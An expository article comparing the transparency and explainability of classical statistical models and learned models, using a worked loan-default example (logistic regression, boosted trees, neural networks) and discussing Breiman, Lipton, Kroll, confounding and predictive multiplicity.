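# Transparency and explainability of machine-learned decisions compared with classical statistical methods

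## How a statistical model and a learned model reach a decision

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use models to make decisions about people. A model is transparent to the extent that people can inspect how it works or how its developers made and tested it. It is explainable to the extent that someone can give an understandable reason for its output. Both properties depend heavily on the kind of model. In a classical statistical model, such as logistic regression, a person chooses the form in advance and estimates a few parameters from data. In a learned model, such as boosted trees, a neural network or a large language model, an algorithm finds most of the form from the data. A person can usually see how a small logistic regression reaches a decision by reading its coefficients, but usually cannot read a learned model this way.

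### A loan application

Take an invented lender that wants to know how likely each applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. It has three facts about each one: card utilisation (the percentage of the credit-card limit in use), the number of late payments on record, and years in the current job. Its logistic regression combines them like this:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.02 × card utilisation + 0.7 × late payments − 0.1 × years in job

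Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model can add up inputs on it without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. To turn a score s back into a probability, the lender computes 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 is a probability of 50%. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 20%, or a score above about −1.39.

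The applicant uses 80% of the card limit, has two late payments and has been in the job for one year. The score is −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 47.5%, and the lender refuses the application. The average applicant, in rounded figures, uses 30% of the limit, has no late payments and has been in the job for five years. That applicant's score is −3.0 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = −2.9, a probability of 5.2%.

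The two scores differ by 2.8. Because the model only adds, the difference splits exactly among the inputs:

| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference × coefficient | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80 | 30 | 50 × 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | −4 × −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 2.8 |

The contributions add up to the full gap in log-odds between the refused applicant and the average applicant, and late payments account for half of it. These shares would differ if the refused applicant were compared with another borrower. They also apply only to log-odds. One more late payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds of both applicants, but it raises the average applicant's predicted probability from 5.2% to 10.0% and the refused applicant's from 47.5% to 64.6%. It is harder to tell whether 0.7 also describes how real borrowers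 behave.

An analyst chose the form of this model, which adds three inputs together. The four numbers in it come from past loans. Fitting means finding the values that make the total logistic loss over past borrowers as small as possible. For a borrower with score s, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) after a default and ln(1 + e^s) after full repayment. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial of a popular machine-learning library, uses the same formula. Confident mistakes add more to the total, so a default by the average applicant would add 2.95 and a default by the refused applicant only 0.74. Boosted trees and neural networks can minimise this same loss on the same loans, so the contrast that follows is between the forms of the models.

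### Boosted trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "two or more late payments?", that ends in a leaf. Boosting gives each leaf a score and builds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the version described here. It was already popular, and 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015 used it.

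Suppose the lender's file holds 1,000 past loans, of which 100 ended in default. Training starts by giving every borrower the same score, −2.20, which is the log-odds of a 10% chance of default. Each borrower's error is the predicted probability of default, p, minus the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The error is therefore −0.9 for each defaulter and 0.1 for everyone else. Each borrower also has a second number, p × (1 − p), which measures how sharply the loss curves at that point and is 0.09 for everyone at the start.

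Now the algorithm sorts the borrowers by each input in turn and computes the benefit of every possible cut. Say 100 borrowers had two or more late payments, and 40 of them defaulted, against 60 of the other 900. The errors sum to −30 in the late-paying group and to +30 in the rest, and the curvatures sum to 9 and 81. For each group, the algorithm squares the error sum and divides it by the curvature sum plus a penalty, which XGBoost sets to 1 unless the user changes it. It adds the two results, subtracts the same quantity for the undivided group (zero here, since the errors cancel), and halves what remains:

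½ × (900/10 + 900/82 − 0) ≈ 50.5

If no cut on utilisation or years in job yields more, this cut becomes the first test in the tree. The algorithm then splits each group the same way, to a depth of six tests under the standard settings.

If the tree had stopped after its first test, the score in each leaf would be minus the error sum, divided by the curvature sum plus the penalty. This gives 3.0 for the late payers and −0.37 for the others. The algorithm multiplies these scores by 0.3 before adding them, a step known as shrinkage, which leaves later trees room to correct the result. The refused applicant, with two late payments, would now have a score of −2.20 + 0.9 = −1.30, or a default probability of 21%. The algorithm then recomputes all the errors and grows the next tree. If that tree made the same single cut, it would add another 0.31 and bring the applicant to 27%, closer to the group's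 actual default rate of 40%.

There are too many possible trees to enumerate, so the algorithm searches greedily, making the best single split available at each point and then moving on. The form of the finished model results from thousands of these local choices, none of which a person made.

According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, the saved model consists of the trees, the starting score and the objective (here, the logistic loss). For each tree, the file lists the input and threshold used in each test, where each branch leads, which way to send a case with a missing value, and the leaf scores. Six levels of tests allow up to 64 leaves, so 300 trees could hold 19,200 leaf scores, compared with four numbers in the logistic regression. To score the applicant, the software runs the three inputs through every tree, adds the 300 resulting leaf scores to the starting score and converts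 the total to a probability. The total is still a simple sum, but each tree can combine all three inputs, so high card utilisation may raise the score a lot for someone with late payments and hardly at all for someone without.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative sums with zero. A network with no layers between input and output, and a logistic function at the end, would be the lender's logistic regression. With two intermediate ("hidden") layers of 16 units each, the network has 353 adjustable numbers, which is still tiny by current standards.

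In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared such weights to knobs that set how the machine turns inputs into outputs. Training begins with small random weights. The software runs the records of a few past borrowers through the network, measures the loss, and works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance of default to a borrower who defaulted. The error at the output is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. If a unit in the last hidden layer output 2, the slope of the loss for the weight joining that unit to the output is −0.9 × 2 = −1.8, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.018. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, gives the slopes for all the other weights. The software repeats this over many small batches until the average loss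 stops falling. The developers then measure performance on a test set of loans not used in training.

Afterwards, only the network's layout and its 353 numbers remain. Sixteen of these numbers multiply the late payments directly, but each feeds a unit that also takes in utilisation and years in job. The next layer mixes the results again, so no single number represents the effect of a late payment. LeCun and colleagues consider this mixing the method's main strength, because the hidden layers learn useful combinations of the inputs that engineers once had to design by hand.

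A large language model is also a neural network, but its developers train it on text, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the next word or word-piece. They then refine it for particular tasks through post-training, which heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a growing source of improvement. Large language models are also far larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Mo and Wu, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*). Such a model does not need separate fixed inputs for utilisation or late payments. A lender could give it the whole application in words and get a written answer, possibly including a reason.

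### Breiman's two cultures

The difference between the lender's equation and its 300 trees is partly one of size, but there is also an older disagreement about what a model is for. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, drew it as a box. Inputs go in, nature does something to them, and outcomes come out. (In this drawing the black box is nature. The habit of applying the phrase to the model itself is a different usage.)

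In what Breiman called the data modelling culture, the analyst assumes that a random process, such as a linear or logistic regression, produces the outcome from the inputs, estimates its parameters, and checks the model with tests of fit and by examining the errors. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the process as complex and unknown, looks for any function that predicts the outcome from the inputs, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and thought this was a mistake. He argued that when a model fits nature badly, conclusions drawn from its parameters describe the model rather than nature.

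Breiman's view came from his thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the fragments a compound breaks into. Standard statistical methods worked poorly because the spectra varied in length. Breiman built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions, using 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing, and got 95% accuracy on compounds with and without chlorine. When he later described the tree method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

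The journal printed replies alongside the paper. David Cox accepted that a purely empirical predictor is sometimes best, for instance in flood forecasting, but pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as the future course of an epidemic. Such predictions are hard to make without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed on this point but still objected to data models as the automatic choice. For the lender, this means that accuracy on held-back loans is good evidence about similar applicants next month but rather weak evidence about applicants in a recession.

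Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac called his field "a great example" of Breiman's problem. The company's engineers had taken an algorithmic approach since the 1960s, claiming only that their formulas did well on the test sample, and they rebuilt some core products every 18 to 24 months because conditions change. Hoadley had fitted a logistic regression with 162 weights, only one of which was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It was a poor model by textbook standards, but it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the test sample.

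Logistic regression can serve either of Breiman's cultures. The lender is modelling how defaults arise if it claims that each late payment really adds 0.7 to a borrower's log-odds of default, and predicting if it claims only that the score sorts applicants well. "Classical" and "learned" describe where a model's form comes from, which is separate from Breiman's division. Later writers have found that division too coarse. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) objects that Breiman repeatedly treated data models and simple parametric models as the same, and credits recent progress to a merging of the cultures. *Considerations Across Three Cultures* (Eloyan, 2021) splits the algorithmic side into interpretable and complex algorithms, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) disputes that algorithmic models have to be complex.

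### Explaining a model, explaining an output, documenting a model

People use "explanation" to mean different things. Explaining a whole model means showing how it turns any input into an output. The lender's equation does this in one line, so it is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form for a person to follow directly. A single short decision tree is also interpretable, even though an algorithm built it.

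Explaining one output means saying why the model gave this applicant 47.5%. For the logistic regression, the table of shares above is the explanation, and it matches the model because it is the model's own arithmetic. Explaining the output of 300 trees or a neural network normally requires running a second method afterward, which produces a post-hoc explanation. If that explanation divides the output among the inputs, it is called an attribution, and Shapley values are the best-known way of computing one. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, so its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually does, is open to question.

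Being able to inspect a whole model does not guarantee a usable reason for one output. XGBoost can export every tree as readable text, so a lender whose model has 300 trees could give them all to a refused applicant. The applicant would have a complete and faithful description of the model but still not know why they were refused.

Documenting a model means recording which past loans the lender used and from which years, what it counted as a default, who set the cut-off at 20% and why, and how the model performed in tests. Almost none of this can be recovered from the finished model. XGBoost keeps the training settings separate from the saved trees, and neither includes the loans. Logistic regression has the same limitation. Nobody can tell from the coefficients −3.0, 0.02, 0.7 and −0.1 whether the lender fitted them to a thousand loans or a million, or whether those loans dated from a boom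 or a recession.

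## Why learned models are called black boxes

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this, some of which have nothing to do with machine learning. A company or government may keep the model secret. The people whose cases it decides may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the model may combine so many inputs at once that its calculations no longer resemble human reasoning, and even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

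A logistic regression can be as opaque as a neural network to people who aren't allowed to see it or lack the skill to read it. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that Hoadley's company, now called FICO, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Interpretability is of little use to a borrower who never sees the coefficients. If the invented lender treats its four numbers as a trade secret, a refused applicant learns nothing beyond the refusal. If it publishes them, applicants who can work with log-odds benefit, and a scorecard that converts the coefficients into points would help most of the others. The mismatch with human reasoning that Burrell describes hardly arises with three inputs, but it begins to arise with a regression like Hoadley's, which had 162 weights.

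*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Under "shallow" opacity, a bank could find out why its system refused someone but doesn't tell them. Under "standard" black-box opacity, the bank's own analysts don't know either. A law can force a bank to disclose what it knows, but that won't help if its analysts don't know why the system refused someone. Under "deep" opacity, which is mainly a privacy problem, nobody can know in advance everything that future methods might extract from a set of data.

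### Four technical causes

The most obvious cause is size. Someone reading one number per second would finish the lender's regression in four seconds and the 19,200 leaf scores of its boosted trees in a little over five hours. Reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take almost 89,000 years. A regression with a million coefficients would also be too large to understand as a whole, but a reader could still look up one coefficient and learn what its input adds to the score.

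Interactions between inputs remove that option. Suppose the lender's analyst replaces the term 0.7 × late payments with 0.3 × late payments + 0.01 × late payments × card utilisation. A late payment now adds 1.1 to the log-odds of someone using 80% of their limit and 0.6 for someone using 30%, so its effect no longer has a single value. One such term is still readable, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs can form four combinations of two or more, ten can form 1,013, and twenty can form 1,048,555 (the formula for n inputs is 2ⁿ − n − 1). In a regression, the analyst has to write in each interaction by hand. Boosted trees pick them up automatically, and a tree with six levels of tests can combine up to six inputs along one branch, which allows 60,439 combinations of twenty inputs. A trained model may rely on only a few dozen of these,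 but nobody has a list of the ones it uses.

In a neural network, the intermediate results also lack names. One hidden unit might respond strongly to high utilisation combined with a short time in the job, and slightly to late payments, while five others each respond to part of the same pattern. The lender could reorder the 16 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, in about 21 trillion ways without changing any prediction. "Unit 7" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a second training run from different random weights would probably spread the patterns across the units differently. Researchers who study how language models work internally have to separate the same kind of mixture on a much larger scale.

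The last cause is how developers specify a learned model. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a rule to a written requirement, as aviation authorities expect for flight software. For example, the reviewer can match the line of code that refuses undischarged bankrupts to the requirement that the lender refuse them. For the boosted trees, developers gave the algorithm only one requirement, to make the logistic loss small, and the training code contains nothing about credit. An auditor can recompute every leaf score, but no person had a reason for the thresholds in the 200th tree.

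The regression's 0.7 comes from minimising the same loss, so nobody specified that number either. But an analyst chose to include late payments in the equation and to have them simply add to the score, and can be asked to defend both choices. The loss also covers only part of what the lender wants. It doesn't account for lawful treatment of applicants or the next recession, and Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability precisely when the training objective leaves out something they care about.

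### Lipton's three tests

Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" mainly criticizes researchers for calling linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable without saying what they meant. The paper proposes three tests of transparency, and the usual ranking of linear models above neural networks does not hold under all of them.

A model is simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's regression easily qualifies. A decision tree with 20 levels can have more than a million leaves, too many to take in, yet any one applicant goes through only 20 tests. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A random forest, which averages many trees grown on random samples of the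 data, does badly on both. With 300 trees of 20 levels, one applicant requires 6,000 tests, which would take more than eight hours at five seconds each. The lender's small neural network needs 320 multiplications, which a person with a calculator could finish in an afternoon. It is easier to simulate than the forest or a regression with several thousand inputs. Researchers still use this criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

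Someone who did all 320 multiplications would get a probability of default but have very little idea of the reason for it. Decomposability, Lipton's test of the parts, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The regression passes if people can understand its inputs, but fails if an engineer has built them from elaborate transformations of the raw data. Even if it passes, its weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Each test in the deep tree is easy to read, but the fifteenth applies only to borrowers who got a particular set of results on the previous fourteen. The forest's parts are readable too, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. The network's hidden units are unclear, even though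 its inputs are easy to understand.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Logistic regression needs some mild conditions for this, such as no input duplicating another. The greedy procedure for growing a single decision tree is easy to follow but doesn't guarantee the best tree. A random forest adds random draws, so two runs produce different trees. Neural networks are the least transparent in this sense. Lipton wrote in 2016 that their training methods worked well in practice but weren't guaranteed to work on a new problem.

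Lipton concluded that linear models clearly beat deep networks on only one of three tests of transparency, whether the training process can be understood. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make its parts hard to interpret. Lipton adds that human decision-makers pass none of the three tests.

### Which questions a computer can answer

A person who cannot follow a model might still be able to use a computer to answer questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation such questions take to answer. It covers only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

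In a points version of the lender's model, two or more late payments score 3 points, credit utilisation above 50% scores 2, and less than two years in the job scores 1. The lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more. The applicant has all three problems, scores 6 and is refused.

- What is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision? One: without the late payments, the score is 3.
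- Is a given set of facts sufficient for refusal, whatever the other answers are? Late payments and high utilisation are, since they already make 5 points.
- What is the smallest sufficient set? Two facts, because no single one reaches 4 points.
- If only some answers are fixed, how many of the possible applicants does the model refuse? Among the four possible applicants with late payments, it refuses three.

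In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can be that fast for every model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Even a machine that solved ordinary hard problems instantly would probably not be fast enough for a "harder" question. The column for boosted trees, which also covers random forests, comes mostly from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025).

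| Question about one output | Linear model | Single tree | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses it | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient set | Easy | Hard | Harder | Harder |
| Count the outcomes | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |

It is easy to find the smallest change that would reverse a linear model's refusal, because each input shifts the score by a fixed amount. The computer ranks the inputs by how strongly they push towards refusal and reverses them in that order until the decision flips. For a decision tree, it works up from the leaves, recording at each branching point the fewest answers that would have to change. Neither shortcut works for a neural network, because reversing one input can alter the effect of all the others.

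The two exceptions in the table prevent a simple ranking of linear models and trees. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for one tree. Exact counting is hard for linear models, but Barceló and colleagues show that a good approximation is easy to compute, and that the exact count is also easy when the weights are whole numbers of modest size, as on a points scorecard. Neither result extends to neural networks. The paper also shows, under a further unproved assumption and for networks with limited numerical precision, that the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with six.

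Bassan and colleagues found that questions about boosted trees become easier to answer when the model has fewer trees, but stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. The running time of their methods grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. With 64 leaves per tree, three trees give 262,144 combinations, and the lender's 300 trees give a number 542 digits long. This favors a few deep trees over many shallow ones, which is nearly the opposite of what a human reader would ask for. Combining linear models is worse, because the questions are already hard to answer for a vote between just two of them.

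These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for some networks and some forests, but they don't show how often a lender would encounter such a model. A computer can try all eight possible applicants on any model with three yes-or-no inputs, but with 50 inputs there are about 1.1 quadrillion. General-purpose logic solvers can sometimes handle large cases, and most software doesn't guarantee the best answer. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that the usual methods for finding a change that reverses a decision return one that works but may not be the smallest, and that in several settings even getting close to the smallest is hard.

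Barceló and colleagues do not present computing time as the correct definition of interpretability. A small change in the type of explanation required can also change how hard it is to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that a computer can easily find a set of facts that guarantees a tree's decision and includes no unnecessary facts, but that the task becomes hard if the facts only have to make the decision probable.

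### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that this attention to mechanism is misplaced. People build a system for a purpose and decide it is good enough to use, so they must have had reasons, which others can examine. Reviewers can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers rejected and how anyone knows the system meets its goals. They can also study its behaviour from outside. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a tool that scores arrestees' risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with outcomes and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

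On this view, inscrutability is a choice made by whoever controls the system. A company makes that choice when it runs a learning algorithm on its data without asking what the result should capture, which Kroll calls malpractice. In one of the paper's examples, a lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and repay their loans. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could dress up for the application, so a proper review should reject the model.

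This is a good answer to a lender that says "the computer decided". It also deals well with secrecy, which research on neural networks can't cure. But the clothing example depends on a reviewer noticing that clothing is a factor. If clothing quality is a column in the data, anyone can delete it. If the lender feeds a network thousands of card transactions, the hidden units may combine purchases at particular shops into a close substitute for clothing quality, and the design documents won't mention it because the designers don't know. Testing could expose the pattern, but only if someone thought to test for it. Kroll concedes that learned models are generally difficult to understand mechanically, that design records usually don't reach the people who need them, and that audits can never guarantee to uncover how a system works.

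*Transparency as design publicity*, which builds on Kroll's argument, suggests that the dispute depends mostly on what people mean by "explaining the model". The paper calls for explanations that let the public judge whether using an algorithm is justified. Design records and test results suit that purpose, and Kroll is right that an explanation of one refusal cannot show whether a lender treats whole groups fairly. But a refused applicant may accept that the lender had good reasons for using its model and still want to know whether the late payments or the card balance led to the refusal.

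## What classical models reveal and what they hide

Unlike the lender's boosted trees, its regression has a coefficient for each input, a standard error for each coefficient, assumptions that an analyst can test, and an exact breakdown of every score. People often draw broader conclusions from these than are justified.

### What a reader can conclude from a regression

The coefficient for late payments is 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2. So among applicants with the same card utilisation and time in the job, one more late payment is associated with about twice the odds of default. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, limits this kind of interpretation to cases where the other inputs stay constant. The interpretation compares different borrowers and doesn't establish how missing a payment would change one borrower's odds.

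The standard error measures how much a coefficient would vary if the lender drew new samples of loans from the same population and fitted the same equation to each. If it is 0.15 here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.99, or an odds ratio between 1.5 and 2.7. The link between late payments and default is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

Statisticians have a similar formula for the uncertainty of a single prediction. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) works through a simple case in which borrowers fall into two separate groups. The variance of a group's predicted probability p is then p(1 − p)/n, where n is the size of the group. The 40% default rate among the lender's 100 borrowers with two or more late payments would typically vary by about five percentage points by chance, and the rate among the other 900 by less than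 one point.

George and colleagues used brute force to measure how far each prediction from boosted trees moved when the model was retrained. They repeatedly drew new outcomes at random from the model's own predictions and retrained it on them. On 13 million US mortgages, the typical movement was under one percentage point for 98% of loans, but about 15 points for the least stable.

These calculations don't account for uncertainty about which equation to use. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* compares several classical models of cardiovascular risk in English primary care. For women with a ten-year risk of 3–4% under the QRISK2 score, the average confidence interval was 3.3–3.6%. Under another model, 95% of the same women had risks between 1.5% and 6.1%.

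An analyst can test some of the equation's assumptions, such as the assumption that a third late payment adds as much to the score as the first. One way to test this is to add a squared term and check whether the fit improves. If an assumption fails its test, the analyst learns where the equation is wrong. Passing means only that these loans contain no strong evidence against the assumption. Boosted trees don't assume a straight-line relationship, so the main check on them is their accuracy on new loans.

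The exact breakdown is the most secure of the four, because it holds even if the equation describes borrowers badly.

### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose the lender replaces card utilisation with two inputs, this month's figure and last month's. It measures both in units of 50 percentage points, so the old coefficient of 0.02 per point becomes 1. The two figures are almost the same for most borrowers, which makes the inputs collinear. The equation gives each month a weight of 0.5 when fitted to one sample of loans, but gives this month 1.5 and last month −0.5 when fitted to a slightly different sample.

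The two scores differ by exactly the gap between the two months' figures, which is usually tiny. The table shows the predicted probability of default for someone with two late payments and one year in the job, like the refused applicant.

| Utilisation last month → this month | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 78% → 80% | 47.0% | 48.0% |
| 100% → 80% | 52.5% | 42.6% |
| 60% → 80% | 42.6% | 52.5% |

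Someone reading the equal weights would conclude that a high balance last month counts against a borrower, while someone reading 1.5 and −0.5 would conclude that it counts in the borrower's favour. The loan file can't be used to tell which reading is right if it contains few people whose balance changed sharply. The negative weight is also plausible, because the same equation can be written as this month's utilisation plus half the rise since last month, which looks like a sensible penalty for growing debt.

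The standard errors do help here. In linear regression, a correlation of r between two inputs multiplies their standard errors by 1/√(1 − r²), and logistic regression behaves similarly. The factor is about seven at a correlation of 0.99. A standard error of 0.1 would become 0.7, and the 95% interval around a weight of 0.5 would run from −0.9 to 1.9, which includes both 1.5 and −0.5. The analyst would know not to interpret either weight alone. Their sum, which is 1 in both equations, is estimated much more precisely.

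A small standard error doesn't guarantee that a weight is meaningful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a model with two inputs, a signal plus a disturbance and the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 subtract the disturbance and recover the signal perfectly, yet the input with the weight of −1 contains no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. The model then needs age to correct the blood-pressure reading, and a doctor who took its weight as evidence that age is associated with the disease would be wrong. Data from more patients would make the weight more precise but would not correct the doctor's mistake.

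### Why a coefficient is not an effect

A regression can adjust only for the inputs it contains. In a teaching example from *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, 200 of 1,000 smokers develop heart disease, compared with 50 of 1,000 non-smokers, so smoking appears to quadruple the risk. But 900 of the smokers and only 100 of the non-smokers follow a certain diet, and about 21% of people on that diet develop the disease whether they smoke or not. Smokers' risk is 1.03 times that of non-smokers among people on the diet and 1.86 times among everyone else.

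The lender's equation leaves out income. If people with low incomes miss more payments and also default more often, part of the 0.7 coefficient on late payments reflects the effect of income. The score may still rank applicants well, since late payments carry some information about income. But the lender could not justify telling the applicant that one fewer late payment would have halved their odds of default.

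Adding income wouldn't make every coefficient an effect either. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for listing all of a regression's coefficients in one table and reading each as the effect of its variable. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, a regression makes the same adjustments for every input, although the inputs play different causal roles.

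A new job with irregular pay might cause late payments, which lead to default. Because the lender's equation holds late payments constant, its coefficient of −0.1 for years in the job excludes this indirect effect. If each extra year also prevented 0.2 late payments, the full effect would be closer to −0.1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.24. Adjusting for years in the job is appropriate when estimating the effect of late payments, but the same equation omits part of the effect of years in the job. *Reflection on modern methods* therefore allows a causal reading only for the one exposure that the analyst designed the model around, and only if the causal assumptions hold. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says the other coefficients are not worth reporting in such a study.

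An odds ratio can also be much smaller for a whole population than for every group within it, even when treatment is randomised. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary example of such a trial. Patients differ in a characteristic that is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and strongly affects the outcome, but is unrelated to who gets the treatment. At every value of the characteristic, treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. For patients at −3 it raises the probability from 4.7% to 33.2%, and for patients at 2 from 88.1% to 98.7%. Across all patients, the average probability rises from 50% to about 61.5%, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

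Both numbers are correct. An analyst who includes the characteristic gets 10 and one who leaves it out gets 1.6, even with no confounding and however large the trial is. Most patients' probabilities are already near 0% or 100%, where multiplying the odds by 10 barely changes them. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) points out that ratios of probabilities don't behave this way. If the lender added a strong predictor of default that was unrelated to late payments, the 0.7 would probably rise without any change in borrowers' behaviour. Two banks therefore can't compare their coefficients for late payments unless their models contain the same other inputs.

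Linear models become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that people usually call a linear model truly interpretable only if few of its weights are nonzero. A bank might turn the card balance into a three-month average, a yearly maximum, a count of months above 90% of the limit and dozens of other columns. One large purchase would change several of them at once, so "with the other inputs held constant" would no longer describe any possible borrower. The inputs' contributions would still add up to the exact score, but no single coefficient would give the effect of a larger balance.

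### Equally good models that disagree

The two utilisation equations would give most applicants the same decision, but other equally accurate models may disagree about many of them. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. Statisticians noticed it well before the current wave of machine learning; *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces it to a 1989 textbook on regression and to Breiman. The "Rashomon set" is the set of models that perform about equally well, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

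*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small artificial example that translates easily to lending. Of 100 borrowers, 25 have neither of two warning signs, 25 have only the first, 25 have only the second, and 25 have both. Everyone with exactly one sign defaults and nobody else does. No linear rule can classify more than three of these groups correctly, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Four rules achieve it, each getting a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 borrowers, and the decision about every borrower depends on which rule the lender picks.

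Marx and colleagues propose two measures of this. Both compare a baseline model with alternatives whose error rate is higher by no more than a set tolerance, such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would be reversed by at least one of these alternatives. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender switched to a single alternative. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. To compute ambiguity on real data, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed each person's prediction, then checked whether it was within the tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk estimates, counting people whose estimate changes by more than a chosen amount.

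Across linear models fitted to eight US criminal-justice datasets, ambiguity at a one-point tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. For re-arrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Two of the COMPAS models had identical error rates, 33.4% on the test set, but being 25 or younger added 0.5 points to the score in one and 10.3 in the other. In the data on violent re-arrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

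The models were also wrong about a third of the time, so they could disagree on many predictions. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. For a lender whose model is wrong about 10% of borrowers, discrepancy could be at most 21% with a tolerance of one percentage point.

Measured ambiguity also depends on how the models are found. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the COMPAS data, they measured an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) got much closer to a full count by varying the training data as well as the settings. With 500 decision trees, it found conflicting predictions for 48% of people in a version of the COMPAS data, compared with 52% for the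 complete set of more than two million trees. It also proposes a measure for individuals, the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority. An applicant whom 450 of 500 models would refuse has a ratio of 0.1, and the maximum is 0.5. The ratio distinguishes people for whom only one model disagrees with the rest from people for whom the models are almost evenly split.

Learned models show the same problem. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) compared random forests trained on different samples of the COMPAS data. For about half of the people, two forests picked at random agreed less than 70% of the time, and for nearly a quarter they agreed only about half the time.

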